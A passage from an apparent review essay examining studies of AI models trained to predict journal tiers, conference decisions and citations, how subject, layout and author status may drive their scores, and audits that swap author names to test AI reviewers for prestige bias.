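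A field with few journals can still be hard to predict. Public administration has fewer journals than psychology but the lowest score. A paper's subject helps a model predict its journal's tier only if journals in different tiers cover different subjects, and several of the top journals in public administration overlap with neighbouring fields.

The results for individual tiers in economics suggest that the model may have sorted papers partly by subject rather than by quality alone. The third tier was one of the easiest to identify. When the model answered "fair", the label for that tier, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 64% for "exceptional" and 48% for "strong". If the model were ranking papers by quality, the middle tiers should be the hardest, because a paper there can be mistaken for one from the tier above or below. The third tier includes journals of health economics, economic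 history and population economics, whose subjects are easy to spot. The top two tiers contain the five leading general journals and a set of broad or mainstream field journals, which publish on many of the same questions.

Results in other fields look more like what a quality scale would produce. In management, finance and public administration, the third tier was the hardest of the four to predict. Those are also three of the four fields with the lowest overall accuracy, so the models may do best where a paper's subject reveals its tier and worse where they have to judge something subtler. But the same pattern would appear if the tiers overlapped in subject.

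A preference for certain subjects can hurt some authors more than others. The bottom tiers contain many regional journals, including *Australian Psychologist*, the *Asian Journal of Communication*, *Borsa Istanbul Review* and the *Journal of Chinese Governance*. A model trained on these labels could learn that a study of Turkish banks is limited work, however good it is. Researchers in Turkey are the most likely to write such a study, and few of them work at the universities that dominate the leading journals. Such a model would put them at a disadvantage even if every referee in the record had been fair and had not known the authors' names.

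A better test would keep whole journals out of training. If a model trained on three of the top psychology journals also recognised articles from the fourth, it would have to be relying on something the journals share. That could still be a common style or a common bias, but not the subject matter of a single journal.

### Shorter pitches, older records and other fields

In one of several checks in management, Gong and colleagues replaced the pitch with a statement of 40 to 60 words that dropped most of the theory and framing. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, or 7 fewer correct answers out of 120. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model from the same family, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Although the two models were about equally accurate on full pitches, they differed greatly in what they relied on. The smaller model seems to have depended on framing, phrasing or the pitch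 format.

GPT-4.1 needed less of the framing, but this does not show that it judged the ideas, because the short statements keep each article's subject and key terms. The statement for the gaming article, for example, still mentions gaming skills, CVs and team sports. Ruling out the subject as an explanation would require comparing ideas of different quality on the same subject.

In another check, Gong and colleagues trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020. It matched the publication outcomes of 46.7% of the recent test pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The older model rated about 50% too many pitches exceptional, and they conclude that journals have raised their standards since then. Topics may also have changed, so an idea new enough for a top journal in 2016 might reach only the second tier today. The older training set was also a quarter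 smaller, which could account for part of the drop. The check still shows that the models learned more than the fashions of the past few years.

The models trained on management did poorly in the other seven fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% there and the three smaller models 32.4% to 33.3%, while models trained on the field being tested averaged 65.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no training on any tiers, averaged about 34%. Even in psychology, GPT-4.1 reached only 43.5% and the smaller models at most 32.5%, compared with 85.5% for the model trained on psychology. Psychology should have been the easiest of the seven for the management models, since their training set includes the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and *Personnel Psychology*.

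If training had mainly taught the models a general sense of what makes a good research idea, more of what they learned should have carried over to the new fields. But fields value different things. The transferred models also rated too many pitches "strong" and too few "limited", which lowers the score even of a model that ranks pitches sensibly. Head-to-head comparisons in the new fields would avoid this rating problem.

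Separately trained models agreed with each other much more than the experts did, which Gong and colleagues take as a sign that the signal lies in the data and not in any one model. It probably does, but models that had all learned the same journal subjects would agree too. All four management models gave the same answer on 12 second-tier pitches, and that answer was wrong for 6 of them. Random mistakes would rarely coincide like that, so the models seem to share a rule that differs from the tiers.

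These questions matter for Gong and colleagues' proposal to let the model fast-track or fast-reject the cases it is most confident about and leave the rest to people. Across fields, the most confident tenth of its answers matched the record 94.6% of the time on average. If the model's confidence comes from recognising a subject, the automatic rejections would fall on whole topics and on the people who study them. The same questions matter for research on favouritism, because other researchers have used this evaluator's scores to measure merit.

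### Accept or reject at machine-learning conferences

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models on accept-or-reject decisions in *PaperScorer*. Their main data set has 24,888 submissions to ICLR, half of them accepted. Because all the papers went to the same conference, a model cannot predict the decision by identifying which journal a paper suits. A second set has 83,656 machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv, which they matched to the proceedings of ICLR, NeurIPS, the computer-vision conference CVPR and others. The models have 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version takes the extracted text as input, and another takes images of the pages.

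Konan and colleagues took more care than most to hide who wrote the papers. They removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements, links to code and the reference list, which can itself give an author away, but citations in the running text remain. Even careful deletion can leave a trace. For ICLR 2024, accepted papers were available only in their final published versions, which included the authors' names. After the names were blanked out, the image model still did suspiciously well, probably because the space they had taken up pushed the introduction further down the page. Konan and colleagues therefore excluded that year's papers.

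Earlier data sets had worse leaks. The developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers automatically, tested its AI reviewer on papers from 2022. Konan and colleagues found author names on every accepted paper in that set and on fewer than 1% of the rejected ones. A model trained on such data could look accurate by detecting whether a paper had names on it.

The image model matched the decision on 68.3% of the ICLR papers and 77.5% of the arXiv papers, while the text model matched it on 66.0% and 74.2%. Guessing would match 50%, because half the test papers were accepted. Real conferences reject most submissions. At ICLR's actual acceptance rate, only 47% of the image model's acceptances would match the conference's decision, compared with 82% of its rejections.

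How high could such a score go, given the luck in peer review? Konan and colleagues estimated a ceiling from the NeurIPS consistency experiment. Let $p$ be the chance that a randomly chosen committee accepts a given paper. Two committees then disagree about that paper with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the experiment, the average of $p$ was about 0.26 and the committees disagreed on about 23% of papers, which gives

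$$E[p^2] = E[p] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E[2p(1-p)] = 0.26 - 0.115 = 0.145$$

They then picked the curve with this average and spread from a standard family, the beta distributions. Under that curve, a predictor given every paper's exact $p$ would be right 80.2% of the time on a balanced test. The figure is rough because it rests on a single experiment at a different conference and on the assumed shape of the curve.

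The ceiling also does not depend on why committees agree. If every committee likes polished prose, a polished paper has a higher $p$, and the estimate counts the increase as predictable signal, just as it would an increase due to sound reasoning. An evaluator could therefore reach 80% partly by learning preferences that have little to do with quality.

The 77.5% accuracy on arXiv papers is closer to the ceiling but harder to interpret. Since arXiv doesn't list rejections, Konan and colleagues treated a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings. Some of those papers may never have been submitted. The accepted papers are often versions uploaded after review, when their authors had had a chance to improve them. For one conference, AAAI, the image model was right nearly 90% of the time, well above the estimated ceiling, which suggests that the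 two groups of papers differ in more than the committee's decision.

The ICLR data has a milder form of the same problem. The paper versions used for training date from after authors replied to their reviewers, and some include material added in response to the reviews. Authors with encouraging reviews have more reason to revise, so the text may contain clues to how the reviews went.

### Length, layout and polish

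Konan and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to countable features of each paper, such as its length, its sentence length and how often it refers to figures. This model can't assess a paper's argument, yet it reached 61.1% on ICLR papers and 62.5% on arXiv papers. Its margin over guessing was about 60% of the image model's for ICLR and 45% for arXiv. Length was the strongest feature in both sets, and longer papers did better. Good papers often contain more experiments, but a well-staffed laboratory can also run more experiments, whatever the merit of the idea.

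The larger models may not use the same features, but several tests suggest that much of what they use is fairly simple. Models with 3 billion parameters did about as well as models with 7 or 14 billion. When the team trained and tested on papers with the pages reversed, accuracy fell by only about one point, though a referee would probably find papers harder to judge in that order. The image model trained on arXiv papers scored only 60.7% on ICLR papers, slightly below the simple statistical model trained for ICLR. What it had learned was mostly specific to its own data, much as with the management models above.

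In one test, Konan and colleagues shrank roughly the first ten pages of each ICLR paper into one image. Accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%, the same accuracy as the model that reads the full text. They suspect that the model responds to a paper's overall look, including its figures, equations and layout. The evidence is suggestive at best, because about 30% of the text was still machine-readable, and a model that could read the title and some of the abstract would have a good deal of information about the paper.

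In a more direct test of presentation, an AI agent edited 30 accepted papers that the text model had rated as borderline. The agent could change the framing, explanations and notation but none of the numerical results. It received the new score after each round of edits and had up to four rounds per section. Some edits raised a paper's predicted chance of acceptance, though not into the model's high-confidence range, and others lowered it. The model can therefore score the same research differently depending on its presentation.

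This is the clearest evidence so far that the text channel works in a trained evaluator. Some of the change in score may be justified, because some edits improved the paper by stating definitions or equations that it had left implicit. The test also cannot establish whether authors with high standing tend to write in ways that raise the model's score. If they do, perhaps because experienced colleagues read their drafts, the evaluator gives them an advantage.

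The image model was most accurate on papers that reviewers had rated very low or very high, and close to guessing on those in between. It may still have learned the status premium, despite doing poorly on the middle papers, where Zhao and colleagues found that institutional prestige matters most at ICLR. The papers were grouped by the reviewers' own ratings. If reviewers overrate papers that sound like the work of a leading laboratory, their ratings already include the premium, and there may be little left to predict among papers rated equally.

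The accuracy figures compare accepted papers with rejected ones, so they don't show how much the evaluator favors authors at prestigious institutions, if it does. Zhao and colleagues sorted the institutions behind ICLR 2026 papers into tiers, so someone could run the evaluator on those papers and check whether its scores rise with the tier among papers of similar merit. This would need a measure of merit other than the ratings.

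People could easily rely on such scores too much. When Konan and colleagues gave their score to an AI reviewer based on Claude, the reviewer's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. But 70% of the papers in that test had been rejected, so a program that rejected everything would have been 70% accurate. They also used the score to reorder the results of a literature search, which moved more of the papers that researchers had cited near the top. If the score favours an elite style, such a search tool would bring papers in that style more readers and probably more citations.

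### Evaluators trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the label. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations. Their model, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct prediction.

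The test for Scientific Judge counts an answer only if it stays correct when the two papers swap places, so random guessing would score about 25%. The best version of the model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than anything in its training data, so what it learned carries over to new papers.

Matching papers by field and year accounts for some fields citing more than others and for older papers having had longer to collect citations, but not for the effect of status on citations. The test on new papers has the same problem, and it may be worse there, because the boost from an author's fame in the Howard Hughes study was concentrated in recent papers. Matching the pairs on the authors' earlier citations as well would help.

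Gong and colleagues criticise citations as a label for similar reasons. They point out that citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, whereas a journal's tier records the gatekeepers' decision itself. Tiers therefore show what gatekeepers want more directly than citations do, but they are not a cleaner measure of quality.

Scientific Judge's written reasoning gives some idea of how it chooses between papers. In one example, it compares a paper on an optimisation algorithm with one on generating training data. It picks the first on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful while methods for generating data change quickly. It also considers practical relevance and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for predicting citations, and they mostly concern the topic. The reasoning barely addresses whether either paper is correct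 or original, which would be hard for a model that reads only abstracts to judge.

### How much training adds

Training made a large difference in some of these experiments and a small one in others. The table compares the best trained model with the best general-purpose model without such training.

| Experiment | Task | Trained | Untrained | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Sort management pitches into four tiers | 59.2% | 38.8% | 25% |
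| Gong and colleagues | Pick the pitch from the higher tier | 84.3% | 78.7% | 50% |
| Konan and colleagues | Predict ICLR's decision | 68.3% | 65.6% | 50% |
| Konan and colleagues | Predict acceptance for arXiv papers | 77.5% | 68.5% | 50% |
| Tong and colleagues | Pick the more cited paper | 82.7% | 81.6% | 25% |

The gap is widest when a model has to learn a particular four-tier scheme. It shrinks to under 6 points when the model only has to pick the higher-ranked of two management pitches, and to under 3 points for decisions at a single conference, where there are no journal subjects to learn. It widens again for the arXiv papers, where the accepted and rejected groups differ in ways unrelated to a committee's decision. The tasks differ in too many respects for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that a good part of the headline gains comes from learning how the researchers built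 the labels.

A small gap between the trained and untrained models doesn't show that the trained models are unbiased, because the untrained models may already share the preferences reflected in the record.

The three teams also disagree about whether a model should reason before it answers. In the first two studies, models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning did much worse than models trained to answer directly. They scored 40.3% against at least 55.0% on management tiers, and at best 56.1% against 68.3% on ICLR decisions. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that good judgement is hard to put into words. Another possibility is that their models learned cues that no one would offer as reasons. Their set-up rewarded an answer only when the written reasoning pointed to the same tier, and it is hard to argue credibly that a paper is weak because it is about happiness.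 This can't fully explain the results, since the ICLR experiment had no such rule and reasoning did worse there too. Scientific Judge, however, gained 13 points from the same general method, so written reasoning can work when the task is to compare two papers.

Tong and colleagues went on to use Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, Scientific Thinker produces a group of $G$ ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ is its share of wins:

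$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. Training makes ideas with a high share of wins more likely. If citations have taught Scientific Judge to prefer the topics of famous laboratories, Scientific Thinker will learn to propose more work on those topics. A bias in an evaluator that only sorts finished papers affects which of them succeed, but here it would also affect which research people take up in the first place.

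## Studies that use AI scores to separate merit from connections

Researchers can also use an outcome-trained evaluator to study the gatekeepers whose decisions it learned from. Most earlier studies of connections had to judge quality by citations, which accumulate after the decision and are partly influenced by it. An evaluator can instead score the text of a draft. Ning Li (2026) takes this approach in *Merit or networks?*, using the economics evaluator he built with Gong and Zhou to study how much good work and good connections each affect where a paper is published.

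### Five measurements of each paper

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is an American research organisation that circulates its members' working papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Li took 6,208 NBER papers issued from 2010 to 2015 and looked up where each one ended up. His ladder has five rungs: no match on his list of journals, lower tier, middle tier, leading specialist journals ("top-field"), and the five most prestigious general journals ("top five"). About 13% of the papers reached the top five, and 31% matched no journal on the list. He then measured five inputs:

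| Input | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Idea score | The trained evaluator's tier for a short pitch without names, from 1 (limited) to 4 (exceptional) |
| Execution | Marks for the full paper's writing, research design, statistical methods, robustness, account of mechanisms, and contribution |
| Connections | Editors thanked in the paper, earlier editorships, ties to editors through co-authors and advisers, place in the co-author network, institutional prestige |
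| Author ability | Earlier publications, earlier top-five publications, recent output, career length |
| Untrained score | The rating that a general-purpose model, with no training on journal outcomes, gives the same pitch |

All the data on authors predate the paper's publication, so ties that resulted from it are excluded. The labels are a little imprecise, however. "Connections" includes institutional prestige, and "ability" mostly measures past success, which is close to status.

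The execution marks also partly reflect the idea. Li's companion study, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), describes how a small general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, applies a six-part rubric to the full text. The rubric's sixth part is data quality in that study, but in the study of connections it is the paper's contribution, which most referees would count as part of the idea.

A regression joins the five inputs:

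$$\text{Placement}_i = w_0 + w_1\,\text{Idea}_i + w_2\,\text{Execution}_i + w_3\,\text{Connections}_i + w_4\,\text{Ability}_i + w_5\,\text{Untrained}_i + \dots + \text{noise}_i$$

Here $\text{Placement}_i$ is 1 if paper $i$ reached a top-field or top-five journal and 0 otherwise. Each $w$ after the first is the weight of one input, and the dots stand for subfield, year and number of authors. Li had all five inputs for 5,848 papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in execution was associated with a 14.8-percentage-point higher chance of reaching one of these journals. The corresponding increases were 7.0 points for the idea score, 4.7 for the untrained score, 2.0 for connections and about zero for ability.

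### Shares of explained variance

The 2.0 points probably understate connections, because the index squeezes very different ties into one number. Li therefore also entered the ties separately and asked how much of the variation in placement each group of measures explains. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation that a regression accounts for. But papers with good execution also tend to have high idea scores, and the credit for what both explain depends on which one enters the regression first. The Shapley method avoids this by averaging over every possible order. With two inputs, $A$ and $B$, the credit for $A$ is

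$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[R^2(A) + R^2(A,B) - R^2(B)\right]$$

If $A$ alone explains 10% of the variation, $B$ alone 8%, and both together 14%, then $A$ gets 8 points and $B$ gets 6.

Li's results depend on which rung of the ladder one looks at:

| Outcome | Execution | Connections | Idea score | Ability | Untrained score | Total $R^2$ of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any journal on the list | 61.5% | 15.3% | 9.5% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
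| Top-field or top five | 37.3% | 24.2% | 16.4% | 13.9% | 8.2% | 19.6% |
| Top five | 15.6% | 38.8% | 13.1% | 18.7% | 13.9% | 17.3% |

Execution matters most for getting published at all, and connections matter most for reaching the top five journals. In the last row, the idea score's share is slightly smaller than the untrained score's, so training on journal tiers gave no visible advantage at the most selective journals.

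These are shares of a fairly small total. Subfield, year and team size raise the $R^2$ in the middle row to 20.6%, which leaves 79% of the variation unexplained. Connections account for about 5% of all the variation in that row and 7% in the last one. Some of the unexplained variation is luck, which no one could predict. The NeurIPS figures from the last section imply that someone who knew every paper's exact chance of acceptance would reach an $R^2$ of only $(0.145 - 0.26^2)/(0.26 \times 0.74)$, or about 40%. If economics journals were similar, Li's inputs would explain roughly half of the variation that anyone could predict.

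### Capture and favouritism

Li calls one advantage of connected authors *capture*, meaning that their papers score higher. Idea scores averaged 2.89 for the half of the papers with no recorded connection and 3.22 for the most connected sixth. Papers with weak connections already averaged 3.19, so nearly all of the rise came between having no connection and having a weak one. Execution scores followed the same pattern, rising from 3.50 to 3.91 and then levelling off.

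The evaluator sees no names, so any effect of authors' connections on its scores must come through the text. Papers by well-connected authors could score higher because the work is better or because they share a style common among such authors. Li claims only that these papers score higher.

Part of this result may come from how much feedback the papers received. Li's strongest measure of connection is a thank-you to an editor in the acknowledgements. A paper that thanks more people is more likely to thank an editor, and has also had comments from more people. When Li added the length of the acknowledgements to the regression, the estimate for thanked editors fell by 32%.

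The other advantage is *favouritism*, which Li defines as better journal placement for connected authors' papers than for other papers with the same idea score. The table gives the share of papers that reached a top-five journal.

| Evaluator's tier | No connection | High connection | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.9% | 14.1% | 12.2 |
| Strong | 7.0% | 22.7% | 15.7 |
| Exceptional | 16.8% | 39.5% | 22.7 |

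The 14.1% is 20 papers out of 142, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 21%. Even 9% would be far above 1.9%. Li concludes that connections add about the same amount at every level of quality, because his regression found no significant interaction between the two. The table doesn't fit this conclusion very well, since the gap nearly doubles from the "fair" papers to the "exceptional" ones.

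The table also controls only for idea tier. Li warns that an estimate of favouritism that ignores execution will include some of execution's effect, and connected authors' papers had better execution marks. Execution probably explains only a small part of the gap, though. Among papers with low idea scores, 8.2% of those in the top third for execution reached the top five, compared with 3.2% of those in the bottom third. But connected and unconnected authors differ much less in execution than those two thirds do.

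A paper's subject could be a bigger problem. The evaluator seemed to identify the "fair" tier in economics partly by subjects such as health, so some of Li's "fair" papers may be excellent papers about health. If connected authors wrote the better papers in that tier, their success would look like favouritism. Li's regression controls for subfield, but this table does not.

Li ran two further tests of whether editors themselves make the difference. The first used links to people who became editors only later as a placebo, since they could not yet have used the position to help a paper. About 70% of the association with thanked editors remained after he subtracted what links to future editors predicted. An author's own editorship failed this test, because becoming an editor later predicted placement at least as well as having been one before. That looks more like talent or a rising career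 than favouritism. The second test checked whether placement jumped when an author's contact joined a journal's board. Placement rose gradually, with no clear jump, though Li considers the test too weak to distinguish a gradual rise from a jump. The earlier study by Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons found that a department's output in a journal doubled during a colleague's term as editor, which is better evidence of an editor's influence.

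Li leans towards the view that soft information explains the remaining gap. He points out that connections lift "fair" papers mostly into top-field journals, where the share published rises from 12.8% to 30.3%, and that papers that thank editors receive more citations. Neither point is very strong, because an editor doing a friend a favour would also find it easier to move a paper up one tier than to the top tier, and well-connected authors may attract extra citations for the same work.

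### The circularity problem

The evaluator learned to predict journal tiers, and Li uses its scores to explain those same tiers. The scores were therefore bound to explain some of the variation in tiers, whether they measure quality or something else that journals reward. Li gives three replies to this objection.

He first removed the 42 papers that had been in the evaluator's training data, which lowered the idea score's coefficient by 3.6%. This addresses only the fine-tuning data. The underlying language models had already been trained on a great deal of text written after 2015, and they may have learned where a famous idea was published.

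Li then compared papers by the same author, using 4,119 papers by 1,174 people. The coefficient on the idea score fell from 0.270 to 0.183, so about a third of the score's apparent effect came from differences between authors. The rest can't come from an author's fixed reputation, but it could still come from the subject or the co-authors, which change from paper to paper.

In his third reply, he replaces the idea score with the untrained one. Among papers in the lowest third by that score, 3.7% of those with no connection reached the top five, compared with 16.7% of the highly connected ones. In the highest third, the figures were 12.9% and 36.7%. Training on journal tiers therefore did not create the favouritism result. This is the best of the three replies, but its value depends on what an untrained score measures.

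Such scores seem to contain information about quality. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro one prompt for each of 60 working papers in economics and social science. Its overall ratings agreed with those of paid experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, GPT-5 Pro read whole papers, while Li's model read only a pitch.

Scores from untrained models can also reflect status. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites a study by Thelwall and Kurt in which models gave higher scores to articles with more citations, in higher-impact journals, and by authors from large Western countries. Those articles may have been better. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, compared four untrained models with human reviewers on 7,083 ICLR papers. Relative to the humans, the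 models rated papers with many authors at top institutions 0.07 to 0.09 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the difference was significant for three of the four models. This is consistent with the models favoring elite work slightly less than the reviewers did. But the comparison controls for quality with a text model trained on the reviewers' own ratings, so it has a circularity problem too.

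AI scores could also reflect what a model remembers about a paper. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested 17 language models on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer-science papers. The models' recall of a paper correlated weakly with its citations (0.15), and questions about authors were the most informative. Li's papers are about ten years older, so there has been far more time for text about the successful ones to enter the models' training data. He reports no test of whether the untrained model recognised the papers.

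A study can also avoid using a quality score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, matched borderline ICLR papers by the similarity of their abstracts, the fluency of their prose, and the ratings and tone of their reviews. None of the language models they used had learned from ICLR's decisions. However, good and bad papers can have similar abstracts, so the match on quality depends on the reviewers' ratings. If reviewers had already favoured well-known institutions, matching on their ratings would hide that bias. The study can therefore show only how area chairs' decisions departed from the reviewers' assessments.

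### Which way the favouritism estimate errs

Li understates favouritism if the idea score reflects status as well as quality, and overstates it if the score measures quality poorly. Both problems are probably present to some extent, and a short formula shows how they combine.

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in average quality between connected and unconnected authors' papers. Let $K$ be the difference in their average scores, which is Li's capture. Let $\rho$ be the score's reliability, meaning the share of its variation within each group that reflects quality. Given a paper's score, the best guess of its quality lies between the score and the average for its group, and $\rho$ determines how far. Two papers with the same score, one from each group, therefore differ in expected quality by $\Delta - \rho K$. If each point of quality raises the chance of acceptance by $b$, and $\pi$ is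 the true premium for connections, the estimate of favouritism is

$$F = \pi + b\,(\Delta - \rho K)$$

Suppose the true premium is 20 percentage points and each point of quality adds 1. If the score is perfectly reliable but gives connected authors a 10-point bonus for their style, and their papers are no better than others, then $F$ is $20 + 0 - 10 = 10$. Half of the favouritism disappears from $F$ because a connected author's paper can reach the same score with lower quality. If instead there is no bonus, connected authors' papers are 10 points better, and the reliability is one half, then $F$ is $20 + 10 - 5 = 25$.

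A 150-word pitch leaves out most of what a referee would check, so the idea score's reliability is probably well below 1. If that reliability were one third, Li's comparison within tiers would overstate favouritism unless at least two thirds of capture was a bonus for status. Overstatement therefore seems more likely when the comparison uses the idea score alone. The full regression reduces the problem by adding execution and the untrained score.

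Some of Li's other controls push the estimate the other way. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain the danger with a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. A regression that compared only workers with equal education would have hidden the harm, because the diploma rule caused it. Li's ability index includes earlier top-five papers. If connections helped an author publish those papers, controlling for the papers hides part of the advantage in the same way.

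Jung and colleagues use all the available data to predict the outcome that the decision-maker is supposed to care about, then control only for that prediction. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, where the outcome was whether an officer would find a weapon. The racial disparities in searches were substantially larger than in an ordinary regression. Journals have no outcome this clear, and citations are a poor substitute.

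The sample also limits the estimate. Even the "unconnected" authors had papers in the NBER series, which places them close to the centre of economics, so the comparison can't measure how much harder it is for a complete outsider to reach the top five.

### What the idea score measures

One standard deviation of better execution was associated with an increase of 0.602 in the logarithm of a paper's citations, or roughly 80% more citations. For the idea score, the increase was 0.123, or about 13% more citations, and only 0.054 among papers in the same journal tier. Li interprets the idea score as reflecting what top journals accept more than what other researchers go on to cite. This is unsurprising given how the evaluator was trained. It also means that "equal idea scores" in his favouritism table is closer to "equally attractive to top journals, judging by the pitch" than to "equally good".

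The execution score produced the stronger result, but it may partly reflect authors' reputations as well as merit. The model that marked execution read the whole paper, and Li calls the idea score name-blind but does not say this of the execution rubric. The model could also have recognised famous papers. However, authors with stronger records received slightly lower execution marks (a correlation of −0.13), so the model was not simply rewarding well-known authors.

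Papers with no match on Li's journal list, the bottom category, averaged a higher idea score (2.85) than papers in lower-tier journals (2.69). Even among the top 1% of papers by idea score, 11 of 63 had no match. Li calls this friction, meaning that promising work can fail to reach the leading journals. But some of those papers may have appeared in journals outside his list, and others may have been weaker than their pitches.

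Li's companion study has a similar difficulty. It compares 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two American Economic Association journals. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, and Li concludes that weak ideas are the AI papers' main problem. That may be right, but the evaluator was trained on labels that put both journals in the top two tiers, so its score was likely to favour the kind of pitch they publish.

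### An untrained referee in finance

The finance study by Lu and colleagues avoids this kind of circularity by using GPT-4o with no training on journal decisions. The model refereed 276 papers from meetings held in 2024, after its training data ended. The team then checked which papers appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. They took the papers from conference programmes, which preserve the version presented, because an online repository may hold only the latest revision. If some of the NBER papers in Li's study were later revisions, their texts may already have included improvements that referees had asked for.

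A paper that scored one standard deviation higher overall was 44% more likely to be published, an increase of 2.9 percentage points from a base of 6.5%. This estimate controls for the authors' school, publication record and editorial experience. The team also tested each part of the score separately and repeated the analysis with GPT-5. The table gives the change in the log odds of publication per standard deviation, with the $z$-statistic in brackets. Results with $z$ above about 2 or below about −2 are statistically significant.

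| Part of the score | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.69 (2.00) | 0.68 (2.31) |
| Exposition | 0.67 (2.68) | 0.49 (1.71) |
| Originality | −0.07 (−0.33) | −0.15 (−0.66) |
| Significance | −0.14 (−0.56) | 0.39 (1.33) |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model can judge whether a paper is correct and clear, but not whether it is important. Giving GPT-4o a well-known guide that stresses importance did not help, and the pattern was broadly similar for 41 accounting papers. The result does not seem to come from GPT-4o remembering which papers were published. When asked about each paper's publication status, it answered that it didn't know for 90% of them, even when given the authors' names, and most of its other answers were wrong.

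But only 18 of the 276 papers were published in those journals, so the estimates are rough. For GPT-4o's originality and significance scores, the data are still consistent with an increase of about 40% in the odds of publication per standard deviation. The estimate for GPT-5's significance score is not far below the one for its exposition score. The two-year window may also matter, because a correct and polished paper can pass through review quickly, while an important but unfinished one may take five years.

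In both studies, sound methods and clear writing were associated with better placement. The findings differ on ideas, since Li's idea score predicted placement even with execution held constant. His evaluator, trained on journal tiers, may have learned what economists consider important, or merely which subjects the top journals publish. That training can't be the whole explanation, because the score Li obtained without it also predicted placement. The papers Lu and colleagues studied had already been selected by a conference, which may have removed most of the unimportant ones and left less variation in importance for a score to detect.

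The results on connections are compatible. Lu and colleagues found no significant advantage for papers with a journal editor among the authors, but their estimate is consistent with odds of publication anywhere from about a third to nearly three times those of other papers. GPT-4o's score predicted publication well for papers without an editor among the authors and hardly at all for papers with one. This would be expected if journals judged insiders' papers on something other than the text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model had also read the title pages, and controlling for the authors' standing can't fully rule out that their names affected its scores.

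## Audits that change the author's name for AI reviewers

Researchers can test directly whether an author's name affects a model's scores by giving the model the same paper again under a different name. The method comes from studies of hiring. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs that differed in the applicant's name. CVs with names common among white Americans received more replies than those with names common among Black Americans.

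An audit of an AI reviewer works the same way and, like the naming experiments with human reviewers, keeps the paper fixed. If $S(t,a)$ is the model's score for text $t$ with author details $a$, the effect of the details is

$$S(t, a_{\text{high}}) - S(t, a_{\text{low}})$$

A model is easier to audit than an employer. An employer would notice the same CV arriving fifty times, but a model keeps no memory between separate requests, so a researcher can have it score the same paper thousands of times.

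### Ten papers, four universities

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had the model assess ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, both as an editor and as a reviewer. The named author was one of 40 invented people at Harvard, Stanford, or a much less famous public university in Massachusetts or California. The audit covered five tasks, included some anonymous copies, and repeated every combination 50 times, for a total of 402,500 responses.

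The model scored papers' quality 1.0% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer when the author came from a less famous university, a difference of at most one point on a scale of 1 to 100. As reviewer, it recommended rejection for 7.2% of these papers instead of 6.7%, a barely statistically significant difference. The editor's scores were lower in the physical, biological and social sciences, and these results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Quality scores differed by gender and race by an average of 0.3% or less. However, women's rate of recommended rejection relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less famous universities than at the famous ones.

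In the paper's larger headline result, showing any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. But only 500 responses came from the anonymous condition, and 1.7% of 500 is eight or nine rejections, so the estimate is less certain than the size of the audit suggests.

Repeating the test also can't make up for having only ten papers, because it measures precisely how GPT-4o-mini treats those ten but gives little evidence of how much its treatment of other papers would vary. All ten had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for weaker submissions. This is plausible because institutional prestige made the most difference to borderline papers at ICLR.

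### Famous economists

In a larger study, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) first collected over 29,000 evaluations of 1,220 anonymised texts from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. Of these texts, 1,000 came from 100 ranked economics journals, 100 came from unranked journals, and 120 were AI-written fakes. All four models gave higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. Models can therefore partly reproduce journal rankings without being trained to do so, whether by recognising quality or through the text channel.

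For the second experiment, the team took 330 of the papers and made 27 versions of each: 20 with an author's name, six with an institution and one with neither. Half the names belonged to leading economists and half were randomly generated. The models rated each version from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

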